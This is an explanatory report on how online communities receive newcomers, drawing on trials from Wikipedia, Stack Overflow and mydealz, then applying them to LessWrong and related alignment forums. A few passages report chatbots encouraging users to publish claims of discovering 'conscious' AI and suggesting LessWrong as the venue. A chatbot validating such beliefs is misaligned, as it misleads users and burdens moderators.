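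Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities*, compared 4,952 first deals from the 90 days before and after the notice was introduced with 35,971 deals by established members, who got no notice. The notice increased comments on first deals by 54%. The comments also became slightly more positive, but negative comments did not clearly decrease.

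Before the change, 38% of newcomers posted another deal within 12 months. The notice raised this share by 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 6.8. The gain is less than a third of the 12-point gap in the newsgroup study, and Pethig and colleagues suggest that a selection effect inflated the larger figure.

The quality of newcomers' later deals did not change. The deals offered similar discounts, included price comparisons about as often and received similar votes. The extra comments were friendly but no more informative than before, which may be why newcomers did not learn more from them.

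The site did not assign the notice at random, and the 90 days after its introduction included Black Friday and Christmas, which may attract a different kind of newcomer. Comparing newcomers with established members accounts for seasonal changes that affect both groups equally, but not for a change in who joins. The researchers checked for such a change by looking at newcomers' second deals, which carried no notice, and found no sign of one.

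### Help before posting

Stack Overflow also tried to improve questions before anyone could criticize them. In 2019 it introduced a wizard, a guided form that explains what to include in a question. According to Stack Overflow's *Research Update*, the company first ran a randomized test on people with a reputation below 111, a group that includes nearly everyone asking a first question. Bad questions fell by 5.1% and good ones rose by 1.1%.

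The company then made the wizard the default for these users, and people asked 777,644 questions with it in about six months. First questions written with the wizard were about 20% less likely to be bad than comparable questions written without it, and they received over 20% fewer unfriendly comments. These figures are less reliable than the test results because people could choose whether to use the wizard. The company also reported the test's 5.1% as an absolute change and the later figures as relative changes, so they are not directly comparable.

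The wizard may have done more to reduce unfriendly comments than the label that asked regulars to be considerate. Good first questions attracted over 70% fewer unfriendly comments than others, so helping people write better questions could spare them criticism even if regulars became no more patient. Stack Overflow did not report whether the wizard improved retention. It noted that people who ask good questions are more likely to ask again, but they may have been more capable or committed to begin with.

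A mentor can give more specific advice than a form. In *We Don't Do That Here*, Ford and colleagues (2018) sent Stack Overflow newcomers who were writing a question to a chat room where experienced users commented on their drafts. The program ran for a month, and mentored questions scored about 50% higher on average than others. Scores don't measure whether askers came back, though, and people who accept mentoring may be willing to put more work into a question anyway. In 2024 Stack Overflow launched a similar program, Staging Ground, where experienced users review newcomers' questions and suggest changes before the questions appear on the main site.

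Wikipedia tried teaching newcomers to edit through a game, an interactive tutorial called The Wikipedia Adventure. Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports that players said in a survey that they loved it, but that in a randomized experiment it did not affect how much newcomers went on to contribute.

### The Teahouse and other welcomes

The best-known attempt to welcome newcomers to Wikipedia is the Teahouse, a help forum where newcomers can introduce themselves and volunteer hosts answer questions politely and promptly. Hosts also seek out newcomers. During the 2012 pilot, they invited people who had made at least ten edits within a day of joining, as well as some whose draft articles reviewers had turned down.

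In *Tea & Sympathy*, Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues report that newcomers responded to only 4.5% of the 7,339 invitations to the help forum sent in its first three months. They suggest that many newcomers had stopped editing before they noticed the message. Early evaluations compared invited newcomers who visited the forum with those who did not. This comparison has a selection effect, because people who have already left don't visit a help forum.

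A randomized trial avoided this problem. Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) describes 14,766 people who had registered within the past 48 hours, made at least five edits and received no serious warning. Each day the trial randomly assigned 50 of them to a control group, which had 3,092 people after screening. A bot invited the other 11,674 to the Teahouse.

In *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) compared newcomers invited to the Teahouse with a control group, using three periods after the invitation and two levels of activity. Two of the six tests were significant. Invited newcomers were more than 10% more likely than the control group to make at least one edit after three to four weeks (p = 0.048) and to make at least five edits between two and six months (p = 0.031). Morgan and Halfaker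 concluded that the invitation improved both short-term and long-term survival.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A common correction for running six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, and neither result is close to that. Three of the other tests were nearly significant in the same direction, but they add little evidence because all six tests used the same people.

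The gain is also hard to attribute to the Teahouse because only about 2% of the people invited ever visited, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Teahouse retention analysis*. Suppose that 10% of the control group and 11% of the invited group were still editing after three to four weeks. That would be one extra editor for every 100 people invited, only about two of whom visited. For visits to explain the gain, half of all visitors would have to have stayed only because of the Teahouse. Nearly a third of visitors also waited at least a month before their first visit, too late to affect the three-to-four-week figure.

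Perhaps the invitation encouraged people who never followed it up, simply by telling them they were welcome. A trial on French Wikipedia tested a similar idea. *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (Bayer, 2021) reports that researchers at Cornell University sent prewritten welcome messages to randomly chosen accounts among 57,084 new ones. The messages had no significant effect on whether people edited within a week or on how long they spent editing. Adding an offer of help from a named person made no difference. The researchers warned that the Teahouse result might be a false positive because of the number of tests.

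The two trials do not directly contradict each other. The Teahouse invited people who had made five edits, while the French messages went to new accounts in general, many of which may belong to people who never meant to edit. An invitation could help people who have started editing without noticeably changing the average across all new accounts.

The researchers who ran the Teahouse trial had expected the invitation to help most when a newcomer had already been reverted or warned, but their early analysis found no strong relationship of this kind. If the invitation works at all, it does not seem to work mainly by making up for bad treatment.

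Another Wikipedia tool, MoodBar, let newcomers report how their first edits were going and get a reply from an experienced editor. Ciampaglia and Taraborelli (2014) found that MoodBar made newcomers more likely to become long-term contributors, though Zhou and colleagues describe the increase as slight.

### Easier first tasks

Many newcomers to Wikipedia do not know what to edit, so the Wikimedia Foundation built the Newcomer Homepage. It suggests edits to articles that need work, sorted by topic and difficulty, from adding links to expanding a short article. It also has help pages and a way to contact a mentor.

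Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, tested the homepage on 27 non-English Wikipedias from February to May 2021. They randomly assigned it to 80% of 244,060 new accounts and counted only edits that were not reverted within 48 hours.

In the control group, 23.1% of people made such an edit within a day of registering. The homepage raised this by about 0.6 percentage points. The paper describes the gain as a 1% increase in the odds, but its coefficient of 0.036 corresponds to an increase of nearly 4%.

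The homepage had no detectable effect on retention in the first two weeks, from one to two months, or from two to six months. The number of edits and the share that others reverted did not change either. For the first two weeks, the 95% interval for the odds of returning runs from about 3% lower to 10% higher. If 22% of people who edit on their first day normally return, the homepage could have added at most about 1.6 percentage points, so the trial rules out a large gain but not one of about a point.

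The small average effect combines two opposite ones. About a quarter of people were trying to edit when they registered, and the invitation to the homepage made them less likely to finish that edit. The Foundation has since changed the design to show them the invitation only after they save their edit. Among people who said they had signed up just to read Wikipedia and had never edited, the share who made an edit rose from 3.8% to roughly 5.7%.

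People who took up the suggested tasks also seem to have made fewer edits they chose themselves. A newcomer who planned to correct an article about her town might add links to an article about a footballer instead. The switch may suit a wiki with a long list of repairs, but it does not increase the total work done.

Bayer (2024), in *"Newcomer Homepage" feature mostly fails to boost new editors*, points out that an earlier trial on four Wikipedias had found that suggested tasks increased both retention and the number of edits in the first week. The larger trial did not reproduce either gain. The researchers had been confident enough in the earlier results to give the homepage to four-fifths of new accounts instead of half. This failure to reproduce the gains is a reason to be cautious about other successes that rest on a single trial, including the Teahouse.

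Warncke-Wang and colleagues concluded that the homepage had not made editing easier. By 2023 the Foundation was testing more structured tasks, in which software proposes a specific change and the newcomer decides whether to make it. For example, the software could highlight a phrase in an article and suggest a page to link it to. This should make a first edit easier to get right, but accepting suggestions may not help newcomers learn to write a paragraph on their own.

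University courses offer much more structure. In the Wiki Education Program, students learn Wikipedia's rules, start with simple corrections and then move on to harder work. One year after the course, 4.2% were still editing, compared with 2.1% of similar newcomers. Pethig and colleagues cite these figures from a 2020 study by Li and colleagues. Retention was still very low, even after a whole course. The comparison was not randomized, so students who choose or are assigned such a course may differ from other newcomers.

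### Awards and thanks

The largest reported gain in a randomized trial came from a purely symbolic award, which Gallus (2017) gave to some newcomers on German Wikipedia for their contributions. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, 42% of recipients were active in the following month, compared with 35% of newcomers who did not receive the award, and the difference persisted over the following year.

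Pethig and colleagues give a smaller figure for the same experiment, a gain of 4 percentage points (13%). The two summaries cannot refer to the same comparison, because a rise from 35% to 42% is 7 points (20%). They may define an active editor differently. Even the smaller gain is about as large as the one on mydealz.

The award went to newcomers who had already contributed, and over a third of the comparison group stayed active without it. The result therefore shows that recognition can keep such newcomers active, but not that it would keep someone whose first edit had just been reverted.

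Thanking newcomers may also help. Wikipedia editors can thank someone for an edit by clicking a button. In another study by the Cornell researchers, receiving thanks made new editors more likely to stay but did not increase the time they spent contributing.

### The effects compared

The table leaves out programs for which there is no figure on retention and no randomized comparison.

| What changed | How researchers compared people | Measure of retention | Result |
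|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that the person being reverted is new | 26 reverters assigned at random | None. Activity over one month | 20 pp fewer newcomers cut back substantially, very uncertain |
| New contributor label on Stack Overflow | Before and after, adjusted for the previous year | Another post between 3 days and 3 months | No detectable change |
| Notice above the comment box on mydealz | Before and after, against established members | Another deal within 12 months | +3.7 pp, from 38% |
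| Question wizard on Stack Overflow | Random assignment | None. Quality of questions | 5.1% fewer bad questions |
| Wikipedia Adventure tutorial | Random assignment | Later contributions | No detectable change |
| Teahouse invitation | Random assignment, 14,766 people | Edits at 3–4 weeks, 1–2 months and 2–6 months | Over 10% higher (relative) on two of six measures |
| Welcome message on French Wikipedia | Random assignment, 57,084 accounts | Any edit within one week | No detectable change |
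| Newcomer Homepage | Random assignment, 244,060 accounts | Edits within 2 weeks, at 1–2 months and at 2–6 months | No detectable change |
| Award on German Wikipedia | Random assignment | Active in the next month, then followed for a year | +7 pp from 35%, or +4 pp in another summary |

### Why most prompts did little

Many of these changes barely altered what newcomers experienced. Stack Overflow's label spared about one newcomer in 100 a negative comment, and about 98% of the people invited to the Teahouse never went there. But everyone chosen for the German award received it, and the notice on mydealz brought newcomers 50% more comments. Differences between the Stack Exchange and mydealz prompts may explain some of this gap. Stack Exchange asked regulars to be considerate, which is easy to agree with and then forget. The mydealz notice appeared where readers type their comments and suggested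 something that takes five seconds, such as thanking the poster.

The programs also reached different newcomers. The award and the Teahouse invitation went to those who had already made several edits, while the French welcome message and the Newcomer Homepage went to new accounts in general. Most people in the homepage trial's control group made no lasting edit on their first day, so there was little early editing to sustain.

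A welcome message that helps committed newcomers could appear ineffective if most of the people who receive it aren't committed. Suppose it keeps 5 more of every 100 committed newcomers and has no effect on anyone else. If only one new account in ten belongs to a committed newcomer, the average gain is 0.5 percentage points. If about a tenth of people normally return, a trial the size of the French one would fail to detect that gain roughly half the time. Awards may therefore appear more effective than welcome messages partly because the programs reached different people.

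But some of the difference probably comes from the contact itself. Commenters on mydealz were reacting to a deal the newcomer had found, and the award recognized edits the newcomer had made. The French welcome message, by contrast, was much the same for everyone. Adding an offer of help from a named person did not make it more effective, so a human signature alone seems to make little difference. Among Wikipedia newcomers who got an answer from a mentor, those whose answer was closer to the topic of their question went on to edit more. These findings fit the idea that newcomers respond when somebody has noticed their work, but none of the trials tested this directly, for example by giving some newcomers specific praise and others a generic compliment.

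Most of the programs also did not address rejection itself. The homepage did not change the share of edits that others reverted, and a label on a question does not stop people from closing it. If rejection causes much of the harm, a friendlier setting will not remove that part of it. Help with drafts is more promising in this respect because it can turn a contribution that reviewers would have rejected into one they accept. Stack Overflow could have used its randomized test of the wizard to find out whether such help keeps people, by checking which askers came back.

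Personal attention is hard to provide on a large scale. An older Wikipedia mentoring program, Adopt-a-User, served about 1,000 new editors between 2006 and early 2011, according to Morgan and colleagues. Over the same period, more than 7,000 new users a month made at least ten edits, so a program of that size could have helped only a small fraction of even the most active newcomers. Thanking someone for a good edit, by contrast, takes a reader a few seconds.

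## How alignment forums receive newcomers

On LessWrong, a moderator reads each newcomer's first post or comment before anyone else can see it. The site, which hosts discussions of reasoning and AI, is the main alignment forum open to newcomers. Two related forums share its software. The AI Alignment Forum is for established researchers, while the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, including through AI safety.

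### Review before publication

Until 2023, LessWrong's moderators approved most first posts and often downvoted the weak ones themselves. Growing public interest in AI then brought many new users. Traffic doubled within a year, according to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, and the moderators decided to turn more people away.

In *LW moderation* (2023), the moderator Ruby ranked contributions from 0 (spam) to 7 (work by the very top researchers). The moderators had been accepting anything from level 2, meaning reasonably well written or earnest. Ruby expected to raise the minimum to between 2.5 and 4; a minimum of 4 would exclude beginners' questions. A higher minimum keeps out more bad posts but also rejects more good ones by mistake. Ruby thought the right balance depended on how many people were arriving, because a site can absorb a few weak newcomers but not many.

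LessWrong can reject posts written in good faith. One moderator explained that the site has particular standards and interests, so it may be the wrong place even for people who are genuinely trying to contribute.

The moderators also began publishing what they reject, usually with a reason. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, this lets other members catch mistakes. Authors who disagree can write to the moderators, raise the matter in a monthly discussion thread or write a post about moderation. LessWrong has no system for re-evaluating rejected posts, so authors have to submit revised versions as new posts.

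According to the announcement, newcomers should now be less afraid to post, since the worst outcome was some feedback from a moderator instead of downvotes from many readers. One newcomer agreed in a comment on Ruby's post, calling the low scores and criticism of their first posts "a jarring experience" and saying they would have much preferred a clear rejection. They also asked people to stop downvoting and criticizing posts that moderators had already rejected. But this newcomer stayed, and those who left after a rejection were unlikely to comment.

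LessWrong holds back newcomers' work, as does the FlaggedRevs system on some Wikipedias. FlaggedRevs hardly changed how many newcomers returned, but unlike LessWrong, it did not tell them when their work was rejected. The Wikipedia result is therefore weak evidence of how LessWrong's rejections affect newcomers.

### The usual reasons for rejection

A copy of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from around late 2024 lists ten rejected posts. Moderators rejected three as "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content", three because they needed a clearer introduction, and four for other reasons, such as ignoring earlier discussion of the topic. Ten posts are too few to estimate how common each reason is.

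Moderators ask for a clearer introduction partly because they have little time, so a newcomer with a good idea can fail by taking too long to explain it. In the 2023 discussion, one moderator compared a first post to "an admissions-essay" and advised newcomers to state their main point in about three sentences. Moderators were also wary of fiction from newcomers, because they could not judge a story from its first few paragraphs and did not have time to read it all.

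Most of the standard messages explain what to do next. For example, someone who overlooks earlier discussion gets advice on where to find it. This is closer to the specific criticism that did no detectable harm on Wikipedia than to an unexplained downvote. Moderators often add a message of their own, but they choose most of the text from a checklist, and a newcomer may not see how a phrase like "muddled reasoning" applies to their post.

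The moderators disagreed about how much to encourage people whose ideas seemed weak. One asked whether to help such a person improve and try again, or to say that "not everyone is cut out for this". Another favored sending beginners' questions to separate threads, where willing members could answer them. A commenter suggested giving newcomers their own section of the site.

### Submissions written by chatbots

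Moderators now have to decide whether a person wrote a newcomer's post. In mid-2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about discovering a conscious or "emergent" AI in their conversations with a chatbot. The posts generally looked AI-generated. One member tested several chatbots and found that all of them suggested LessWrong as a place to publish such work.

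Moderators' figures for these submissions don't agree:

| What a moderator reported in mid-2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| New users to process each morning | About 30, often 60 |
| Share rejected as AI-written | More than half, probably over three-quarters |
| Average from a colleague's table for the previous month | About 8 a day |
| The same average in earlier times | Less than 1 a day |
| Comments missing from the table | 80 in that month |

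Adding the comments to the table gives about 11 a day, a little over a third of the 30 users. Raemon suggested two reasons for the gap: moderators often put the task off, so submissions pile up, and the first estimate may have combined different groups of users. The table is probably more reliable than an impression formed while clearing a backlog, but it may not cover every kind of AI-written submission.

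These figures only roughly show how many people try to join. If the 30 users a day were all different, nearly 11,000 people a year would submit something, compared with 6,581 who had published a post on LessWrong by May 2026. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives a lower figure of about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users, some of whom had presumably posted before.

The submissions also changed in content. About eight months after the first estimate, Raemon reported fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more about machine-learning experiments run with AI help. The submitters often said that they weren't experts but had made a reasonable effort to check their work. These posts are much harder to judge than the earlier ones because a genuine newcomer from another field might introduce themselves the same way. Moderators sometimes disagreed about whether a post was legitimate.

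LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI-written text in March 2025. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* told people who used AI as a writing assistant to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, and to vouch for everything in the result. It now also says that first-time writers may not include any AI-written text. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

In 2026 LessWrong changed its rules on AI writing for established members. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires them to put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in a labeled block. Software already rejected newcomers' posts that scored above a threshold on a test for AI writing. The moderators extended this to established members and planned to lower the threshold for everyone. They admitted that they had enforced the old rules mostly consistently on newcomers but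 "very inconsistently" on established members.

Newcomers still face a stricter rule, which a later version of the announcement describes as "closer to a zero-LLM policy". The announcement advises people who are not fluent in English to write in their own language and ask an AI for a word-for-word translation. The moderators say such translations don't usually trigger the detector, but give no error rate.

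The detector seems to miss some careful uses of AI. Neel Nanda, a well-known alignment researcher, objected that the new rule appeared to cover several of his popular posts, which he had written with substantial AI help. A moderator replied that all of them scored zero on the detector and were acceptable. So an experienced writer can use AI heavily without being flagged, while a beginner who uses it clumsily may never get a post published.

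The moderators' main argument for the rule is that readers want to know what the author believes. If a reader asks why an author is so confident in a claim, the author should not have to admit that a chatbot chose the wording. Another argument is that an AI-written post, like an AI-generated pull request, is no longer evidence of effort. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, from the EA Forum, argues that such posts also make it harder for readers to notice good ideas from newcomers.

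In *A Letter to the Editor*, a new LessWrong member who had read through the site's rejected posts to learn the rules was surprised that moderators had rejected so many of them as suspected AI writing.

### Karma and automatic limits

Once a moderator approves a first post, readers vote on it. The votes add up to the author's karma, and members can cast strong votes that count for more than ordinary ones. LessWrong also uses karma to limit how often people can post. The announcement of the automatic limits gives these rules as of January 2025:

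| Author's karma | Comments allowed | Posts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| Total of −1 or lower | 1 a day | 1 every two weeks |
| −15 or lower on the last 20 posts and comments, from at least 4 downvoters | 1 every three days, if total karma is 500 or less | 1 a week |
| −30 or lower, from at least 5 downvoters, with a negative total | 1 a week | 1 every two weeks |

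The comment limit in the last row counts only votes on the past month's contributions, so that people can recover. When more than one rule applies, the strictest takes effect.

The limits in the first two rows affect newcomers most, and they also apply to an author's comments on their own posts. Suppose a newcomer publishes an argument and six readers raise objections. Answering them all takes two days. If the newcomer's total karma falls to −1, it takes six days, and by then most readers may have moved on. Anyone who doesn't know about the limit may think the newcomer has no answer.

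On the news sites that Cheng and colleagues studied, people whose comments were badly received went on to comment more often. LessWrong's limits stop newcomers from responding this way. That may prevent angry arguments, but it also keeps newcomers from correcting misunderstandings quickly.

A single downvoter can trigger the negative-karma limit, because new users with negative karma are more likely to be spammers or very confused. The announcement admits that this will sometimes be unfair to people posting in good faith, and compares it to being caught in a spam filter. In *LW account restricted*, the moderators describe the limits as a way to get users to change how they post, and say the limits should be lifted once they do.

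Some users have been more upset by the limits. One wrote that they had waited seven days to post a comment and were considering leaving the site. A moderator agreed that such a harsh limit after a single exchange seemed "quite bad". Another user complained that people could be limited if whoever they were arguing with strongly downvoted just a few of their replies.

The moderators had tried to prevent this by requiring several downvoters for the harsher limits. But they found that people who comment a lot collect a few downvoters even if most readers like their work, so strong downvotes from one more person can push them over the threshold. This flaw mostly affects active members. The moderators believed that the limits affected very few people, but they did not publish a count.

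### The other two forums

Only members can publish directly on the AI Alignment Forum. Most newcomers post on LessWrong and hope that someone promotes their work to the smaller site. One critic described this as "a waiting-and-hoping game" and suggested a separate channel for new authors. If nobody promotes a post, its author can't tell whether members judged it unsuitable or never read it. But the post stays on LessWrong, where people can read it and reply, so its author loses less than a contributor whose pull request gets no response.

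The EA Forum has adopted LessWrong's automatic rate limits. One member worried that a committed minority could use strong downvotes to silence unpopular views. The member proposed applying a limit only when about two-thirds of votes were negative, and letting newcomers appeal to a moderator.

Its policy on AI-written text is more permissive. Since July 2026, software has labeled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide whether to keep reading. Authors can dispute a label. Before that, the forum asked authors to disclose AI use themselves, but some reported trivial uses and others hid substantial ones.

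A newcomer whom LessWrong rejects can sometimes find an audience on the EA Forum. One such newcomer posted *Issue with AI alignment* there, explaining that a personal blog would not have brought the feedback they wanted. They also wondered how many other people LessWrong had rejected in a similar way.

### The dispute over a prolific critic

On August 22, 2025, LessWrong's head moderator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz, one of the site's most persistent critics, for three years. Moderators had already restricted Achmiz to three comments per post per week, and Habryka had spent about 100 hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

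In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka describes a typical exchange. Achmiz comments on a post with a short question implying that its author has done something wrong. The author writes a long reply, which Achmiz dismisses as inadequate. When the author objects to the implied accusation, Achmiz denies making one. The author eventually gives up, feeling that many people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

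Habryka thought answering a critical comment well usually took about five times as long as writing it. The post's author is also under more pressure to keep replying, since nobody blames a critic who stops. Few people vote on comments deep in a discussion, so a handful of Achmiz's supporters could make LessWrong as a whole appear to side against the author.

A moderator had earlier told Achmiz that one prominent contributor named him as their reason for leaving, and that three or four others said they participated less because of him or people like him. At least five more users had complained about him by name. Authors on LessWrong can ban people from commenting on their posts, and more of them had banned Achmiz than anyone else.

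Achmiz denied that he had misunderstood LessWrong's standards and said he disagreed with the moderators about what they should be. In the 2023 discussion, he had also argued that nobody should trust a set of rules if its critics could not comment on it. A moderator partly agreed and said that any official version should appear where everyone could discuss it.

*Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026), by a friend of Achmiz, defends the value of his questions. The friend often believes they have understood an idea, then finds they couldn't have explained it in their own words. They regard Achmiz as unusually good at noticing when he doesn't understand something. On this view, an author who can't answer his questions may have discovered a gap in the argument.

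Habryka accepted part of this defense. He thought Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming like a professional network, where people praise each other and keep their criticism private. But he was more worried that the site would become a place where people sneer at others' work and stop offering new ideas. When he asked people about LessWrong's culture, more than half described it either as a place that forces you to organize your arguments or as one where posting is unrewarding. Achmiz's comments had often contributed to both impressions.

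The two sides also disagree about why particular people left. In the discussion of *Three Missing Cakes or One Turbulent Critic*, a moderator told Benquo, an established author, that conflicts with Achmiz and another member seemed to be roughly why Benquo had left. But the moderator accepted some of the other concerns Benquo had raised about the site.

These accounts make it plausible that persistent criticism drove some authors away, but they cannot show how many. Moderators hear more often from people upset enough to complain than from those who improved a post after a hard question. Most of the named complaints concern established contributors. Newcomers may be more easily discouraged, but the dispute provides little direct evidence about them.

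### Measuring whether newcomers return

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how often newcomers to these forums return after a rejection or a low score. A researcher could do one for LessWrong with public data. *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of the site from May 2026, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments, with their authors, dates and scores.

The researcher could find each author's first post and check whether the author posted or commented again between two and six months later, a period similar to the one used in the main Wikipedia studies. Only 1,904 posts have a negative score, and many will not be first posts. But if 500 authors started with a negative score and 20% of them returned, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference in return rates, though the comparison would not explain the difference.

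A more serious problem is that the scores include votes cast long after publication. Readers may go back and upvote the first post of someone who stayed and became well known. First posts by people who stayed would then have higher scores even if early votes had no effect on who stayed. Recording scores a few days after publication would solve this for new posts.

The May 2026 copy also leaves out everything moderators rejected. To track the rejected authors, a researcher would need to match names in the public moderation log with later posts and comments. Selection would still affect the results, especially since many of these authors submitted text from a chatbot.

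LessWrong's staff could run a better test by comparing newcomers whose AI-detector scores fall just above and just below the rejection threshold, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues did with flagged edits on Wikipedia. If the staff kept the scores from before they lowered the threshold, they could also compare posts that passed under the old threshold with similar posts rejected under the new one. Both comparisons would mostly cover borderline AI-assisted posts, so the results would apply less to newcomers who wrote every word themselves.

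The public data could also help with the dispute over Achmiz. A researcher could compare first-time authors whose posts he commented on with those whose similar posts he ignored. The comparison would have a selection effect because he chose where to comment, but it would include authors who left without complaining.

### How much the field depends on forums

AI safety is a small field. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time, roughly 600 of them in technical research. If a forum discouraged even ten future researchers a year, the field would lose the equivalent of nearly 1% of its current workforce each time.

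People can enter alignment research without posting on a forum. Some take courses, study for a doctorate, or join a training program such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. People can also read LessWrong for years and then apply for a job without submitting anything for review.

Existing surveys do not show how many people in AI safety started by posting on forums. In a 2020 survey by the funder Open Philanthropy, people working on or interested in risks to humanity's long-term future named LessWrong among their influences. But someone who only read the site could give the same answer as someone whose first post led to a career. To distinguish them, a survey would need to ask when people first posted, how others responded, and whether this affected their decision to enter the field. It would also need to include people who considered AI safety and then left.

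## What the evidence predicts for alignment forums

Nobody has published newcomer return rates for alignment forums, so predictions have to come from studies of other communities. Some differences between those communities and alignment forums suggest that a bad first response does more damage on a forum, while others suggest that the damage matters less to the field.

### How forums differ from the communities in the studies

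A Wikipedia edit can take a minute, while a research proposal may take weeks of reading and days of writing, so a newcomer whose proposal fails has lost more work. Someone who finishes a proposal is also likely to be more committed than someone who corrects a date. On both Wikipedia and Community Notes, rejection seemed to multiply the odds of returning by about 0.6. If it did the same on a forum, the return rate would fall from 10% to about 6% among casual newcomers, but from 50% to about 38% among committed ones. A forum with unusually committed newcomers could therefore lose more people per rejection than Wikipedia does. This argument doesn't apply to people who had a chatbot write their proposal in ten minutes.

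Research proposals are also harder to judge. If a newcomer proposes training one AI system to report when another is lying, one researcher may think the idea is hopeless because the first system could lie too, while another may see the start of a useful experiment. Moderators will therefore turn away some good proposals, and authors can't easily tell whether theirs was one of them. This could make rejection less discouraging, because authors can dismiss a verdict that experts would dispute, or more so if they take it as a judgment of their ability. The difficulty of judging proposals also makes helpful criticism harder to write. A beginner can easily follow advice to cite a source, but may not know what to do after reading that their argument assumes its conclusion.

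Criticism probably affects newcomers more on LessWrong than on Wikipedia, because the critic may be someone whose essays got them interested in AI safety, while the person who reverts a newcomer on Wikipedia is usually a stranger. A few people also write much of the criticism. If one person comments on a third of all first posts, a forum could improve many newcomers' first experience by changing how that person comments.

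Expert replies would be hard to supply, however. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS training program, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that AI safety organizations have too few senior people to supervise beginners. Forums would need many of the same people to write expert replies, whereas thousands of Wikipedia editors can explain how to cite a source.

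A small number of people may also produce most of the valuable research. Even on Wikipedia, Zhou and colleagues found that the most active 1% of newcomers made half of all article edits in the two weeks they studied. If research is similarly concentrated, retention is a poor measure of how much research a forum loses when it rejects newcomers. A forum could keep 40 more people without gaining any research, or lose one person who would have started a new line of work. MATS Research suggests that the field may gain more from people who set research agendas than from more people working on existing ones. Moderators may find such people's first posts especially hard to judge, because unfamiliar ideas can look confused.

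People who leave a forum can stay in the field by taking a course, applying for a job or publishing a paper. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of full-time workers in AI safety nearly tripled from about 400 in 2022 by 2025. The field grew even though LessWrong began rejecting more posts during this period, but it might have grown faster without the stricter moderation.

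Newcomers face obstacles on the other routes too. According to MATS Research, organizations prefer to hire people they have worked with or whom a trusted colleague recommends, which puts newcomers without contacts at a disadvantage. A shortage of reviewers can affect papers as well as forum posts. SocArXiv, a site where social scientists share papers before journals publish them, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to reduce moderators' workload and encourage authors to distribute their work elsewhere.

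People with an established career in another field can leave most easily. In a public argument with Habryka, an academic alignment researcher recalled an economist who had posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong. The researcher said that commenters attacked the paper's assumptions without engaging with the theory, and that the economist apparently never worked on alignment again. Habryka suspected the story was misleading because the researcher would not identify the post.

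AI systems now do part of the research, which affects how much a forum gains by keeping a newcomer. The people MATS Research interviewed said that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. If they are right, forums will gain less by keeping an average newcomer and more by keeping one with good judgment. Newcomers who get no reply on the forum can also ask a chatbot for feedback, which may make silence less discouraging. But chatbots have also encouraged people to submit worthless posts about conscious AI.

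### Five predictions

Effects on alignment forums are more likely to match the earlier findings in direction than in size. The probabilities below are rough judgments, and the predictions cover only newcomers who write their own posts.

Softer wording alone will probably (about 80%) change the share of rejected newcomers who return by less than 2 percentage points. LessWrong's rejection notes are already civil, which leaves little room for improvement. Neither prewritten welcome messages on French Wikipedia nor the tone of replies in newsgroups had a detectable effect. The main reason for doubt is the experiment with reworded Wikipedia warnings, in which one version seemed to keep many more newcomers editing for a few days. The prediction does not cover insults from other users, which may do much more harm than a stiffly worded note.

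There is about a 50% chance that getting no reply to an accepted post discourages a newcomer as much as having a post rejected. Silence from a Wikipedia mentor seems to do less damage than a rejection, but a forum is more like the newsgroups, where replies seemed to matter more. Commenters on news sites were more likely to leave after no feedback than after downvotes. Rejected authors on LessWrong usually get a reason, while someone whose post attracts no comments may never find out what was wrong with it.

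Prompt, specific replies will probably help newcomers with specific questions more than those who don't know what to work on (about 70% likely). For example, a researcher can tell someone whether a particular experiment has already been done, but a single reply may do little for someone who asks how to help with AI safety. This prediction rests mostly on the Wikipedia mentor study, which has weaker evidence on reply speed than on question type. Zhou and colleagues also found that newcomers with how-to questions edited less after replies that pointed them to policy pages. That could easily be chance, because it was one of 114 associations they tested, but it gives forums a reason to check whether links to introductory reading help.

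Holding first posts for review will probably (about 75% likely) lower the return rate among accepted newcomers by less than 2 percentage points if moderators decide within a day or two. Holding edits for review on 17 Wikipedias lowered the return rate by only about one percentage point, but Tran and colleagues used a lenient definition of returning and could have missed a loss of longer-term contributors. Delays may matter more for comments than for posts. LessWrong's moderators have acknowledged that a conversation may be over by the time they approve a newcomer's first comment. Quick review is possible even on a large site. Volunteers on German Wikipedia decide on nearly all held edits within 24 hours.

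Rejection by a senior figure will probably discourage newcomers more than rejection by a peer (about 65% likely). Reverted Wikipedia editors showed this pattern, though a selection effect may partly explain it. The difference could be larger on a forum, where newcomers often know the critic's reputation. But criticism from a well-known researcher is also attention, and some newcomers may prefer it to polite comments from strangers.

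### What a better response could gain

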